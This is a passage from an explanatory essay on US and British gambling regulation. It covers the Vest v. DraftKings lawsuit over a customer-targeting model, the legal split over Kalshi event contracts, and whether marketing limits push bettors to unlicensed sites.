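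The proposed class action *Vest v. DraftKings*, which a West Virginia customer filed in Boston on September 30, 2026, deals more directly with the model. According to *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026), the complaint alleges that the model used dozens of data points per customer, including daily account balances, and incorporated a second model of how likely each customer was to stop gambling. DraftKings allegedly began building similar models for sports betting around the same time. The plaintiff says he received about 70 messages in 30 days, some after he had not bet for a few days.

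Most of this account of the model comes from the New York Times investigation, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm it, but the legal argument is new. DraftKings tells customers in its privacy notices that it "may use" their information to assess whether they are playing responsibly. The plaintiff argues that this statement was part of his agreement with DraftKings and that the company used the data for the opposite purpose. The word "may" weakens his argument, because a company that says it may do something hasn't clearly promised to do it. No court has ruled on any part of the case.

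Companies have won several related cases. In March 2026, Joseph Leeson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, dismissed DraftKings from a class action over addictive design, holding that state law doesn't require sportsbooks to police their customers' habits (Edelstein, *One Sportsbook Lawsuit Involving DraftKings Tossed, Another Gets Filed*, 2026). The same week, a federal court in Washington, DC, threw out a suit to recover thousands of people's losses under a local version of an eighteenth-century gambling law (Bloomberg Law, *Major Sportsbooks Defeat Washington DC Gambling Recovery Suit*, 2026).

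Customers have done better with claims that promotions misled them. Bloomberg Law's *DraftKings Unable to Stop New Jersey Gamblers' Fraud Lawsuit* (2025) describes a ruling that let two men pursue claims that DraftKings misled them about its promotions' rules. A Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss the main claim in a case about a "$1,000 Deposit Bonus" (Edelstein, 2026, *Class Action Suit Moves Forward Against DraftKings*). In Illinois, a federal judge let a suit over "risk-free" bets proceed and said that the app's interface could count as a product (Bloomberg Law, *DraftKings, FanDuel Cases Push Bounds of Design Defect Case Law*). That could make design defect claims easier to bring there.

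All three rulings came early in their cases and decided only that the claims could continue. They also concern misleading offers, and a company can describe a bonus accurately and still send it to the people it will hurt most. The lawsuits may matter more for the evidence they uncover. If *Vest* or the Baltimore case reaches the stage where the companies must hand over documents, the plaintiffs can ask for the model's target and the results of its randomized tests.

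### The gap between sportsbooks and event contracts

A sports bet and an event contract on the same game can look almost identical to a customer, but American law may treat them differently. State gambling regulators license sportsbooks and set their rules on marketing, data and self-exclusion. Kalshi argues that its event contracts are federally regulated derivatives, and that federal law overrides state gambling law. If Kalshi is right, a state rule such as the Massachusetts ban on promotions based on inactivity protects sportsbook customers but not prediction market customers.

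Federal appeals courts disagree. In April 2026 a divided court found that Kalshi was reasonably likely to succeed against New Jersey, temporarily keeping the state from enforcing its gambling law against the company. Holland & Knight (2026) stresses that the ruling was preliminary. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win* quotes the dissenting judge, Jane Roth, who called Kalshi's contracts "virtually indistinguishable" from bets at DraftKings and FanDuel.

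In November, in another preliminary ruling, a different appeals court refused to protect Kalshi from Maryland's gambling law. Two judges agreed on the result for different reasons, according to *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland* (Tupikova, 2026), so the decision gives other courts less guidance than a united one would. The disagreement between the two courts makes the Supreme Court more likely to take up the question.

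The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has pressed the exchanges it regulates to ease their geographic restrictions. The agency is also writing rules on event contracts and took comments until the end of April. Its existing rules are mainly meant to keep markets fair and orderly, and they don't require a self-exclusion list or limit the terms of a bonus.

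Brokers and sportsbooks are both involved in the dispute. Robinhood has challenged Massachusetts's power to stop the company's sports contracts, and a judge reopened the case in January after Robinhood added a second exchange as a partner, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Gets Massachusetts Sports Betting Challenge Revived* (2026). DraftKings faces three lawsuits over its prediction-market app. In one, a customer alleges that the company misled people into believing the app was lawful and safe. DraftKings told Front Office Sports that the app complies with federal law.

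A company that runs both a sportsbook and an event-contract app may know from the sportsbook that a customer is at risk and still be free to send her offers for event contracts. Britain has largely avoided this problem because it treats sports exchanges as gambling. Betfair, where customers bet against each other much as they do on Kalshi, holds a gambling license, and British marketing rules cover such exchanges. The United States could solve much of this problem without deciding whether event contracts are bets if it applied the same limits on targeting to any app that takes money on the result of a game.

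### Whether strict rules send customers to unlicensed sites

The industry's main objection to marketing rules is that they drive customers to unlicensed sites, which ignore limits on bonuses and may not pay winners. *Gambling Commission introduces ban on mixed product promotional offers*, by the law firm CMS, reports that critics of the British bonus rules made this objection and also argued that the ban on mixed bonuses would hurt smaller operators most. The objection came up again in autumn 2026, after the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) examined gambling advertising and operators' reliance on high-spending customers. The committee called for an advertising ban, and *Industry challenges evidence behind Lords' bid for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026) reports objections about disputed data, the timing of reforms and the black market.

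The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. A loss limit stops a customer from placing a bet she wants to place, so she has a reason to look elsewhere. If she gets fewer emails, she can still place any bet she likes at the same site. In the Australian trial, people who opted out of marketing reported betting less overall, at least for two weeks. The cap on wagering requirements might keep some customers at licensed sites, because it makes those sites' bonuses better value. A full advertising ban is riskier, since new customers may find it harder to tell licensed brands from unlicensed ones if neither can advertise legally.

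Displacement to unlicensed sites also has to be large before it cancels out the benefit of stopping targeted offers. Suppose 1,000 customers lose £100 each a month with the offers and £80 without them. A rule that stops the offers saves them £20,000 a month. If some customers then move to unlicensed sites and lose £200 a month there, the group's losses would exceed the original £100,000 only if more than about one in six moved. If those who move lose only £100 a month, the group's losses never exceed £100,000, however many move. The calculation leaves out other dangers of unlicensed sites, such as missing self-exclusion tools, which matter most to the customers with the worst problems.

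No one appears to have measured how many customers leave because of a marketing rule. The Gambling Commission's *Blog posts* lists new research from October 2026 on what pushes people toward illegal sites, but stated reasons can't show how many would have stayed without a particular rule. In the United States, customers who leave are more likely to go to a prediction market than to an illegal site. They can download its app from the same app store, sometimes from the same company that runs their sportsbook.

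A regulator could measure the effect of its next marketing rule by introducing it at different times for randomly chosen customers. It would follow a sample who agree to share their bank records and add up their payments to licensed operators, known unlicensed sites and prediction markets. It would then compare the totals for customers already under the rule with those for customers not yet under it. Some unlicensed sites take cryptocurrency, which bank records may not show, so the regulator would also need to survey the sample.
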